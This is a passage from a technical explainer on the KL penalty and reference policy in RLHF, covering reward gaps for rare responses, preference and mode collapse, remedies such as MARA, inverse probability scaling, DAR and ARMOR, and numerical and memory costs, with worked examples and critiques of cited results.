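A KL penalty limits the damage from responses that the reward model overrates, but it also holds back good responses that the reference policy rarely writes. People call this a limit on the model's "expressivity", a word that covers two separate problems. A network may be unable to represent a certain policy, for example because it is too small, or it may be able to represent that policy but be trained on an objective that favours a different one. The reference policy changes which policy is best under the objective, not what the network can represent. Some sources may credit this point to "Koh and Liang (2022)" and "Fu et al. (2022)", but searches found no such papers.

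The formula for the best policy assumes that the network can represent any distribution over responses. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) points out that this assumption often fails in practice, for instance when limited computing resources restrict the choice of model. A more capable network would still be limited by the objective. *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated four-legged robot that can walk to any of several goals. Even if the policy is flexible enough to represent several routes, maximising reward alone favours only the best action in each situation. To learn several routes, the robot needed both a flexible policy and a bonus for randomness in the objective.

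### The reward a rare response needs

Under the best policy for a given β, the odds between two responses are the reference's odds multiplied by e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β). Suppose the reference makes y₂ k times as likely as y₁. The two become equally likely when the exponential equals k, which requires a reward gap of

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β · ln k.

If k is one million and β is 0.1, the required reward gap is 0.1 × 13.8 = 1.38. For a Bradley-Terry reward model to learn that gap, people would have to prefer the rarer response 80% of the time. The table gives the required gap and, in brackets, the matching preference rate.

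| How much rarer under the reference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand times | 6.9 (99.9%) | 0.69 (67%) | 0.07 (52%) |
| A million times | 13.8 (99.9999%) | 1.38 (80%) | 0.14 (53%) |
| A trillion times | 27.6 (almost 100%) | 2.76 (94%) | 0.28 (57%) |

The same rule predicts the β at which the policy switches from one response to another. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, using a small artificial problem with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The rule predicts a switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the answer more likely under the reference at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward one at β = 0.10.

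A factor of a million is small for whole responses. If each token has a probability of 0.5, adding 20 tokens makes a response about a million times less likely. But there are far more long responses than short ones, so applying the formula to a group of responses is often more useful. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the formula holds for their total probability. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference policy's answers expresses uncertainty. At β = 0.1, the best policy expresses uncertainty in half of its answers only if those answers earn 0.69 points more than the others.

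### Responses the reference never writes

A response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the best policy, however high its reward, because giving it any probability above zero would make the KL divergence infinite.

Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, because their output layer normally gives every token some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every response a positive probability, the best policy does too, and describes this as avoiding collapse. But a positive probability can be too small to matter. If the reference would write a certain correct proof once in 10²⁰ attempts, even the 22,000-fold increase possible with β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1 would leave it at less than once in 10¹⁵.

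The swapped divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), puts no direct penalty on responses that the reference never produces. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy under this penalty can include such responses if they earn the highest reward. Using k3 in the loss gives the same gradient as the swapped divergence, so in theory it has this advantage over the usual penalty. In practice, the policy still has to sample such a response before it can learn from it.

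### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

Suppose a prompt asks for a drink, and 60% of raters prefer "tea" to "coffee", which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that the reward model matches this preference exactly and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. At β = 0.1, the best policy raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, which gives 57.7 to 1, so it answers "tea" 98% of the time.

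In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call it "preference collapse" when the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. They focus on references that already strongly favour one answer, which distorts the result even at β = 1. The table combines both effects and shows how often the best policy suggests tea when 60% of raters prefer it.

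| Reference suggests tea | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 50% of the time | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% of the time | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 1% of the time | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

No single β gives 60% in every row. A high β preserves the reference's bias, and a low β exaggerates the majority's preference. Xiao and colleagues also show that the reference's bias remains even if a developer replaces KL with another divergence from the same broad family.

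They sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt, using Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to check whether real references are this lopsided. The reference usually made one response in a pair overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward model's predictions were much more even. They suspect that differences in length cause this. If so, the result is weak evidence about the reference's opinions. A model could recommend tea and coffee equally often and still give a particular sentence about tea a far lower probability than one about coffee because it is longer.

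### Matching the raters' preferences

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty whose best policy would reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, so that

π(y | x) = e^(r(x, y)) / Σ e^(r(x, y′)).

Suppose the objective adds a term R(π) that depends only on the policy's probability for the response. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so r + R(π) + π · R′(π) must be the same for every response. In a policy that matches the raters, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

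R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π · R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

Neither constant affects which policy is best, because C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's objective and C₂/π averages to C₂ times the number of possible responses. Without them, the objective is the average of r − log π. This is equivalent to the developer dropping the reference and adding a bonus for randomness with a weight of 1. In the drinks example, the best policy chooses tea 60% of the time.

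This objective is equivalent to using a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference that makes every possible string of tokens equally likely. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, most of them gibberish. If a sensible answer scored 20 points higher than each gibberish string, it would be 485 million times as likely as any one of them, but gibberish would still make up almost all of the policy's output.

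In tests with OPT-1.3B, the model trained without the KL penalty failed to write readable text. Its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is token by token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for a model trained with the penalty. With Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 7.15 without the penalty and 5.48 with it.

Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference back as a filter. If the reference gives a response a probability of at least α, their revised method applies only the bonus for randomness. Otherwise, it applies the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1. To test how closely the policy matched the reward model, they took two responses to each prompt and calculated the KL divergence between the two models' preferences. At β = 1, the revised method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.17 to 0.89 for OPT-1.3B. The paper also reports a larger reduction for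 OPT, from 1.16 to 0.68, but for that run they multiplied the reward model's scores by ten, which made the target preferences much more extreme than the raters'.

These results are still far from a match. A policy that always gave a response that the reward model expects people to pick only 21% of the time would have a divergence of 1.57. In the OPT run that reached 0.89, entropy (a measure of the output's randomness) was 1.57, compared with 1.84 for the ordinary method, even though the new objective rewards randomness. Responses also averaged 241 tokens instead of 89. The experiments also differ from the theory, because the proof applies the threshold to whole responses, but the values of α that the researchers tested, from 0.1 to 0.5, seem sensible only for single tokens.

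Matching raters is also the wrong goal for many prompts. If 90% of people prefer a clear explanation to a muddled one, a policy that matched them would give the muddled one 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this and want preference matching only for questions of opinion or taste. A developer would then have to decide which prompts those are. Even for questions of taste, the method matches preferences between individual strings, not between the opinions they express. If there were a thousand equally good ways to recommend coffee and only one to recommend tea, the policy would nearly always recommend coffee.

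### Why several good answers become one

Mode collapse means that a model produces only one or a few kinds of answer when many would be good. People often attribute it to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is said to favor a single mode, or peak, while the swapped one, KL(π_ref ‖ π), supposedly covers them all.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from fitting restricted models. A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks can only fit one peak or stretch across both, depending on the direction of the divergence. A language model can represent both peaks, so the question is whether the best policy has both. They count a policy as covering the good answers only if it gives every good answer a high probability, which is a stricter standard than giving every answer some probability.

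By this standard, the best policy fails in two common situations. The first is when rewards differ slightly and β is low. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The second is when all correct answers earn the same reward, as they do when a program checks them. The best policy then keeps the reference's ratio between them, whatever the value of β. If one correct proof is 15 times as likely as another before training, it is still 15 times as likely under the best policy. The same holds for the swapped divergence.

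Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), applies the reward gap rule directly. It takes the good response that the reference finds likeliest, z, as an anchor, and replaces the reward of every response above a quality threshold with

r(z) + β · log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ).

Suppose two correct answers both earn 1, and one is a million times less likely than the anchor under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, its new reward is 2.38. The added 1.38 is the amount required to make it as likely as the anchor.

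The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2, with equal rewards for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Many of the MARA runs wrote both about equally often. The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat with a learned reward model, and scored the results with both that model and a separate one.

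| | Training reward | Separate reward model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual divergence | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, swapped divergence | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so ordinary training caused no clear loss of diversity by this measure. Only the swapped version of MARA shows much of a gain. A measure of differences in meaning did fall during training, from 0.220 to about 0.19, and MARA didn't restore it. The improvement on the separate reward model is more encouraging.

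MARA also has the string-counting problem that affects preference matching. Its target makes all responses above the threshold equally likely, so a rambling, oddly worded answer that barely passes gets the same probability as an excellent one. Stranger wording also gets a larger bonus, which could reward the policy for exploiting the reward model's errors.

### Expected reward as the cause

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the cause is the practice of maximising average reward, and that a KL penalty only works against it. Without a penalty, a policy with one adjustable number per outcome changes the odds between outcomes i and j at the rate

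d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · A_i − p_j · A_j,

where p is an outcome's probability and A is its advantage. Each outcome's own probability multiplies its advantage because the policy learns more often from what it writes more often.

Suppose a problem has two correct final answers, each with a reward of 1. The policy writes one with a probability of 0.4 and the other with 0.2, and is wrong the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. But probability times advantage is 0.16 for the first and 0.08 for the second, so the gap between their probabilities grows even though both answers are equally good. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, makes a similar argument and describes a rule that stops reinforcing an action once the network predicts its value correctly.

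As wrong answers disappear, the advantages of the correct ones shrink towards zero, so the gap widens more and more slowly. If every outcome earns the same reward, the advantages are zero from the start and nothing changes. With a KL penalty in the reward, every advantage becomes zero at the best policy π*, and the odds stop changing there. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the gap grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable with or without a KL penalty.

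The two papers agree that better exploration alone wouldn't fix the problem, because the KL-regularised objective becomes average reward as β approaches zero, and average reward doesn't favour covering several good answers. Both change the reward so that rarer good answers get a higher reward. They disagree about correct answers with equal rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that the best policy keeps the reference's ratio between them, while Sinha and colleagues find that training widens it. The experiment with 1 and 2 fits Sinha and colleagues' account better. An optimal policy would have kept the base model's mixture of the two numbers, so the optimum alone evidently doesn't explain how a run gets to a single answer.

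#### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues' remedy divides an outcome's reward by its probability, which cancels the multiplier in the equation. The outcomes' probabilities then settle in proportion to their rewards. The method estimates each probability from a group of responses to the same prompt. If six of eight responses give one correct answer and one gives a different correct answer, the rewards become 1/0.75 = 1.33 and 1/0.125 = 8. GRPO then runs as usual on the new rewards.

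HypoSpace is a benchmark where each problem has a known set of valid answers. The researchers used a KL penalty in every run and measured how many of these answers the trained models found.

| | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules for DNA interactions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, and they come from tasks where it is clear which responses count as the same answer. However, the method is sensitive to its settings, and its result on causal graphs ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and how strictly the researchers limited the scaling. The table gives the result from the best setting.

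This method would be difficult to use for RLHF. In open-ended chat, nearly every response in a group is unique, so all the estimated probabilities are equal. The method then multiplies every reward by the same factor, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that factor out. A developer would first have to sort the responses by meaning.

The other obstacle is the prompt shift. Rewards of 3 and 1 would give a 75/25 split, but adding 100 to both would change it to 50.5/49.5. With scores of −4 and −6, the target makes no sense. Inverse probability scaling needs rewards with a meaningful zero, which comparisons within a prompt can't provide. Sinha and colleagues also say that the method doesn't apply directly to PPO with a learned value model.

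### When the limit is useful

Developers often want the reference policy to keep the trained model from producing certain outputs. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian view, the reference is the prior, and it also supplies knowledge that the comparisons don't cover. If the reward model gives two answers the same score, the optimal policy keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference, so the model doesn't have to relearn facts that no rater judged.

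The reward gap rule also protects fluency. Suppose each token in a garbled 50-token response is a thousand times less likely under the reference than the tokens in a normal answer. At β = 0.1, the reward model would have to overrate the garbled response by about 35 points before the best policy wrote it as often as the normal one. Preference matching without a reference failed on OPT-1.3B, which shows what can happen without this protection. Xiao and colleagues put the reference back to filter out unnatural text, and MARA still relies on the reference to set the odds among poor responses.

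The penalty discourages the policy from making rare responses more common, whatever the reason they are rare. If the reference repeats a popular misconception a thousand times as often as the truth, and raters don't check the facts and like both answers equally, the best policy also repeats it a thousand times as often. Lowering β, the penalty's weight, wouldn't help, because both answers earn the same reward. Correcting the mistake takes either a better reference or a reward that favours the truth.

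## How the reference policy makes optimisation harder

The formula for the best policy describes the policy that training would reach if optimisation were perfect. Real runs often stop short of that policy or collapse before reaching it, and the reference policy can contribute to both problems.

### Two anchors

Clipping limits how far each PPO update moves the policy from the sampling policy, while the KL penalty pulls it towards the reference. The sampling policy and the reference start out as the same model but move apart during training. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that the two restraints increasingly conflict as this happens. In their account, each update has to stay inside one region around the sampling policy and another around the reference. The overlap between these regions shrinks as the two policies move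 apart, until it excludes higher-reward policies that PPO could have reached safely.

They propose putting both restraints into one "dual-KL" objective,

J(π) = E[ A(x, y) ] − β · [ α · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_old) ],

where A is the response's reward minus the sampling policy's average for the prompt, and α divides the penalty between the two policies. The penalties combine into one because their logarithms add up:

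α · log(π/π_ref) + (1 − α) · log(π/π_old) = log[ π / (π_ref^α · π_old^(1−α)) ].

The objective therefore penalises distance from a single interpolated reference, proportional to π_ref^α · π_old^(1−α). If the original reference gives a response a probability of 0.1% and the sampling policy gives it 10%, the interpolated reference gives it about 1% with α = 0.5 and 6.5% with α = 0.1. The best policy for one round of training is

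π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^α · π_old(y | x)^(1−α) · e^(A(x, y)/β).

As the sampling policy improves, the interpolated reference gives good responses more probability, and the next round can make them more common still.

He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored the responses during training and also judged the results on 1,000 test prompts, so the win rates measure much the same thing as the reward.

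| | PPO | Dual-PPO | Dual-PPO-Clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 9.07 | 9.52 | 9.58 |
| Win rate over the starting model | 80.87% | 88.40% | 90.37% |
| Win rate over PPO | | 58.52% | 60.39% |
| Clips the policy's updates | Yes | No | Yes |
| β | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| α | | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Weight of the penalty towards π_ref | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |

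The settings in the lower half of the table make the upper half hard to interpret, because both dual versions used a much weaker penalty for moving away from the reference policy, a learning rate three times as high and a quarter as many passes over each batch.

### Do the anchors conflict?

Neither restraint sets a hard limit on how far the policy can move from the reference. Under the KL penalty, the policy can keep moving away as long as the gain in reward outweighs the added penalty. Wang and colleagues note that, for a suitable β, the penalised problem corresponds to maximising reward within a fixed distance of the reference; however, setting β does not by itself determine that distance.

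Clipping limits change relative to a policy that is itself updated with every batch, so it restricts how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move over the whole of training. Even within a batch, the limit isn't strict. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that clipping acts only on the tokens that the policy sampled, so the probabilities of all other tokens can still drift. *OR Else* (2026) likewise notes that clipping doesn't by itself limit KL divergence.

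The dual objective also leads to the same place as the ordinary one. Suppose training continues until the policy stops changing, so that π* and π_old are both equal to π. Dividing both sides of the formula for π* by π^(1−α) gives

π^α ∝ π_ref^α · e^(A/β), and therefore π ∝ π_ref · e^(A/(αβ)).

The prompt's average reward cancels, which leaves the ordinary best policy with a KL coefficient of αβ. In the earlier three-response example, the reference gave the highest-reward response, C, a probability of 0.1%. With α and β both at 0.5, exact dual-KL updates would raise that probability to 20%, 74%, 90% and 94% in the first four rounds, approaching 96%. Ordinary RLHF with β = 0.25 has the same optimum. The pull towards the sampling policy affects how many rounds the policy needs to reach it.

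The best result in the table, from Dual-PPO-Clip, also doesn't fit the explanation. Dual-PPO-Clip keeps PPO's clipping and its penalty towards the reference, and adds a penalty towards the sampling policy, which should make any conflict worse. With α = 0.9, only a tenth of the KL penalty is towards the sampling policy, and even that may have no effect. PPO code usually computes the penalty once, when it collects a batch. At that point π equals π_old, so log(π/π_old) is zero for every token. Unless the code recomputes the penalty after each update, Dual-PPO-Clip is ordinary PPO with β = 0.009.

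He and colleagues also varied β and plotted reward against KL divergence. The dual versions earned more reward at equal divergence, and their lead grew as divergence increased. Both objectives have the same family of best policies, so perfect optimisers would show no such gap. The gap must therefore come from how well each run optimised its objective. Comparing runs at equal divergence removes the effect of PPO's heavier penalty, but the differences in learning rate and passes per batch remain. PPO was rather sensitive to its settings in their preliminary tests, so these differences could matter a lot. The comparison lacks a PPO run with β = 0.009 and the settings of the dual versions.

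### Replacing the policy gradient with weighted imitation

He and colleagues' main method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), keeps the dual objective but doesn't use PPO. Since π* has a formula, training can move the policy towards it directly by minimising KL(π* ‖ π). The only part of this divergence that depends on π is −Σ π* · log π. Estimating it from the sampling policy's responses means maximising

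E[ (π_ref / π_old)^α · e^(A/β) · log π(y | x) ].

DAR uses supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, with more weight on those that earned high rewards and less on those that have become much more likely than under the reference policy. It needs no value model. It samples four responses per prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward to get the advantages, normalises these over the batch and caps each weight at 20.

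In the main experiments β was 0.05, so the weight e^(A/β) reaches the cap of 20 at an advantage of only 0.15 standard deviations and falls to 0.05 at −0.15. Even if a response has become e⁵⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy, α = 0.1 raises the advantage needed to reach the cap only to 0.4. Most responses therefore get either the full weight or almost none, which is close to imitating the better responses and ignoring the rest.

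This worked well. GPT-4-Turbo compared each method's answers with those of the starting model:

| | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| RLOO | 77.6% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

These are averages over three runs, taken at each method's best checkpoint. DAR's lead was smaller in a test that used α = β = 0.5 and a reward model trained on human preferences. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, DAR's length-corrected win rate against the starting model was 54.2%, compared with 52.3% for RLOO, 50.5% for GRPO and 49.8% for imitating the best of four responses.

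The switch to imitation seems to account for much of DAR's success, and the results don't show that merging the two anchors helped. When He and colleagues optimised the same dual objective with a policy gradient, the reward collapsed during training, and Dual-PPO's results varied widely between runs. Their plots of DAR's reward against KL also make the method look better because they use the divergence from the interpolated reference. With α = 0.1, a policy 50 nats from its starting point but close to the sampling policy would appear at 5 nats or less.

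The penalty for moving away from the original reference policy was still useful. Without it (α = 0), responses became needlessly long and 8% never reached the end marker.

### A reference that is too sure of itself

A reference policy can cause trouble by giving almost all its probability to one action, especially in situations where that action is wrong. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied this in simulated robots. Their reference learned from expert demonstrations to predict a bell curve over possible movements, with a mean μ₀ and a variance σ₀². If the policy being trained has mean μ and variance σ², the divergence between them is

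KL = log(σ₀/σ) + [ σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ] / (2σ₀²) − ½.

Suppose the means of the policy and the reference policy differ by 0.3, and the policy's variance is 0.01. The divergence is 4.5 if the reference's variance is also 0.01, but 48 if it is 0.001. The gradient also becomes about ten times as large, because it contains the term (a − μ₀)/σ₀² for an action a. Both the divergence and the gradient grow without limit as the reference's variance approaches zero.

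Rudner and colleagues tested how the reference policy's variance affects training. They used a reference whose mean performed at 60% of the best possible level and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. Smaller variances produced larger penalties and gradients, and the policy being trained learned less or collapsed. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

Neural networks can become this narrow unintentionally, because training on demonstrations rewards accuracy near the demonstrations and does not constrain the variance elsewhere. In Rudner and colleagues' tests, the variance fell towards zero away from the data, where the reference policy's mean was also least reliable. The penalty then pulled the robot strongly towards bad movements. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 kept the penalty finite but did not stop it from pulling the robot towards those movements.

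To fix this, they replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from its data. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, they kept the reference policy's mean the same and changed only its variance estimate. Policies trained with neural network variances reached success rates of at most 20% and later got worse. With the Gaussian process, the policy succeeded nearly every time.

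This result carries over to language models only in part. Tokens have no variance and no distance from one another, and the policy gradient doesn't differentiate through the chosen token, so the term with 1/σ₀² never arises. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, describe the nearest equivalent. They write the gradient of the KL divergence as

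E[ ∇log π · ( log(π / π_ref) + 1 ) ],

and point out that the logarithm has no upper limit as π_ref approaches zero. It grows slowly, though. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5, the logarithm is 13 when the reference gives it one in a million and 27 when the reference gives it one in a trillion. At β = 0.05, the penalty rises from 0.66 to 1.35 points. That can outweigh the reward for a good response, but it is far from the explosion in the robot experiments.

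Melo and colleagues did measure larger gradient spikes with a KL penalty, but a different mechanism may explain them. GRPO normally puts the k3 estimate in the loss, where the multiplier is 1 − π_ref/π. This never exceeds 1, however rare the token is under the reference. But its magnitude, like k3 itself, becomes very large when the policy samples a token whose probability it has cut to almost zero. In the earlier example, where the policy had cut a probability from 0.5 to 0.001, the multiplier is −499. Even at β = 0.001, this contributes about −0.5, which is comparable in size to an ordinary advantage.

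The risk of confident mistakes is the part of the robot result that probably does apply to language models. A supervised model that has seen one phrasing many times may give it 99.99% of the probability. At β = 0.05, the penalty for switching to any alternative is then nearly half a point per token, even if the alternative is better. Rudner and colleagues didn't test language models, and a Gaussian process over tokens wouldn't be a practical fix.

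### Forgetting and stalling

A policy can also lose abilities that the reference had. For example, the reference might solve a problem in ten equally common ways, and after training the policy might almost always use just one of them.

| Probability of each abandoned method | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.23 | 3.9 |
| 0.000001 | 2.30 | 10.1 |

The usual divergence, in the middle column, can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30, even if the policy stops using the other nine methods entirely. At β = 0.1, the penalty for losing them is therefore at most 0.23 points. The swapped divergence keeps rising as the probabilities of those methods approach zero.

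In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute a failure in reasoning models to this weakness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. Accuracy on training problems kept improving, while accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked and then fell. They went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference and resumed training with a KL penalty. Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline. With β = 1, the model stayed stable but stopped improving. Raising β reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref) sharply but KL(π_ref ‖ π) much less.

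The direction of the divergence can't be the whole explanation. The main runs used k3 in the loss, whose average gradient is that of the swapped divergence, which does penalise forgetting. Runs with k2, which has the gradient of the usual divergence, failed in the same way. Both estimators use only text generated by the policy. Once the policy has nearly stopped using a method, that method seldom appears in a batch, so even a correct penalty gives little signal to bring it back.

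ARMOR addresses this directly by adding one correct response from the reference to every group of responses. It also replaces the policy in PPO's probability ratio with a mixture,

ρ = [ α · π + (1 − α) · π_ref ] / [ α · π_old + (1 − α) · π_ref ],

and drops the KL penalty. The mixture loosens clipping for tokens that the reference considers likely. If π_old gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the reference gives it 0.2, ordinary clipping with ε = 0.2 stops rewarding an increase at 0.012. With α = 0.8, the mixture moves that point to 0.022, so the policy can relearn a lost token faster.

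The table compares each best checkpoint from before the decline with the same model after at least 200 further steps of ARMOR. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, another mathematics competition. QAE is a variant of GRPO with a different baseline.

| | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6% → 45.8% | 60.5% → 62.3% |
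| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1% → 44.8% | 56.8% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 45.6% → 54.3% | 70.6% → 72.2% |

The gains in the last column are much smaller, which suggests that ARMOR mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. Huang, Wu and colleagues chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, so those scores are probably a little too high, but accuracy also rose on the other two tests.

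With only the reference's responses, training was stable but levelled off at a lower accuracy. With only the mixture, accuracy rose further than under DAPO and then collapsed. Widening the clipping range by a fixed amount worked less well than the mixture. In RLHF, no program can confirm that a response from the reference is correct, so a developer would have to rely on the reward model to choose it, and training might repeatedly reinforce one of the reward model's mistakes.

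#### When a stronger penalty doesn't help

Two other studies also found that a KL penalty slowed learning or failed to prevent collapse.

| | Training | Values of β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ARMOR* | Mathematics, continued from the best checkpoint | 0.001 to 0.1 | Decline came later |
| | | 1 | Stable, no improvement |
| Melo and colleagues | Mathematics, high learning rate and small batches | Below 1 | Collapse |
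| | | 1 | Less collapse, lower accuracy |
| *Kevin* | Programs for graphics processors | 0.001 and 0.01 | Slower learning, no more stable |

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained QwQ-32B to write fast programs for graphics processors. Long runs ended in repetitive nonsense. About 15 steps before the nonsense appeared, the model's reasoning, which had always begun with "Okay,", started to open with phrases such as "Okay Amigos". Adding a KL penalty to the loss made the reward level off early and didn't prevent the breakdown. Limiting each gradient's norm to 0.05 and dividing the loss by a constant instead of by each response's length delayed the breakdown until step 100. Baronio and colleagues could do only a few runs, so their ablation is weak evidence about how much a penalty slows learning in general.

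A KL penalty is poorly suited to preventing sudden collapse. Its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference and grows only after the policy has moved, so one bad update can cause collapse before the penalty has much effect. Clipping has a similar weakness, because every ratio is 1 at the first step on a batch, so nothing is clipped. In Melo and colleagues' runs, clipping at ε = 0.2 failed to prevent collapse when they reused each batch, and tighter clipping reduced accuracy.

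Their alternative, curvature-aware policy optimisation (CAPO), estimates how far each token's update would move the policy before making it. Computing this for billions of parameters would take too much memory, so CAPO uses only the network's last layer. It leaves out tokens whose predicted effect on the policy or the objective is too large. CAPO rejected fewer than 8% of tokens and stayed stable with five times the standard learning rate and a twelfth of the usual batch size. With these aggressive settings, it needed up to 30 times fewer responses to match the accuracy of GRPO with standard settings. Much of that saving comes from the aggressive settings, which also made GRPO learn faster until it collapsed.

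All three studies used rewards that a program can check. A developer using a learned reward model has more reason to accept slower learning, because the penalty would also hold back some overoptimisation. Shah and colleagues' runs showed that a well-placed penalty can also steady the training of reasoning models, even if it can't stop a single destructive step.

### Rounding errors

Rounding can distort PPO's ratio as well as the KL penalty, since both compare log-probabilities. Near −5, values in the 16-bit format bfloat16 are about 0.031 apart. Log-probabilities of −5.02 and −5.04 both round to −5.031, so their difference disappears. Log-probabilities of −5.01 and −5.02 round to −5 and −5.031, which triples their difference.

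Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, ran PPO on five models with 70 to 410 million parameters. In models with fewer than 200 million, they found probability ratios above a million during the first updates, which they attributed to bfloat16. Rounding two log-probabilities can't produce such a ratio alone, because even when they are near −20, it changes a single token's ratio by at most about 13%. The errors must also have built up inside the network or over many tokens. The paper's formula for the ratio also divides by the supervised reference's probability instead of the sampling policy's. If the code did the same, the policy's real drift from the reference would have enlarged the ratios too.

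Haque and colleagues switched the policy, reference, value model and reward model to 32-bit numbers during PPO. They also skipped any small batch whose average ratio exceeded 5, and restored the previous weights whenever an update produced an invalid number. All 15 of their runs then finished stably. Converting only the policy would leave rounding errors in the penalty, because the penalty is calculated by subtracting the reference's log-probabilities from the policy's.

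### The cost of a second model

A reference policy with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, and one with 405 billion takes up 810 GB. Using 32-bit numbers doubles these figures. Melo and colleagues note that the extra copy has led some developers to drop the penalty, and that CAPO needed only about 2 GB in their experiments.

The reference still takes less memory than the networks that PPO trains. With the Adam optimiser, training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and running averages, or 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter policy. A frozen reference of the same size adds an eighth to that, while a value model of the same size doubles it. The reference also has to process each response only once, after the policy has written it.

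A developer can avoid the second copy by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, and freezing the rest of the network. Switching the adapter off turns the policy back into the reference. Haque and colleagues found that some software also froze the adapter without warning, so PPO appeared to run but the policy never changed. They fixed this by merging the supervised adapter into the main weights, using the merged model as the reference and attaching a new adapter for PPO. A KL divergence that stays at exactly zero after several updates is a sign of this fault.

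## Moving, loosening or removing the reference policy

If the KL penalty is keeping a run from improving further, the developer can change the reference policy during training. The simplest change is a reference reset, in which the code replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy every few hundred steps.

### Resetting the reference

Suppose each round of training reaches its best policy before the next reset. The first round ends at

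π₁ ∝ π_ref · e^(r/β).

The second round uses π₁ as its reference, so it ends at

π₂ ∝ π₁ · e^(r/β) ∝ π_ref · e^(2r/β),

and after k rounds the policy is

π_k ∝ π_ref · e^(kr/β).

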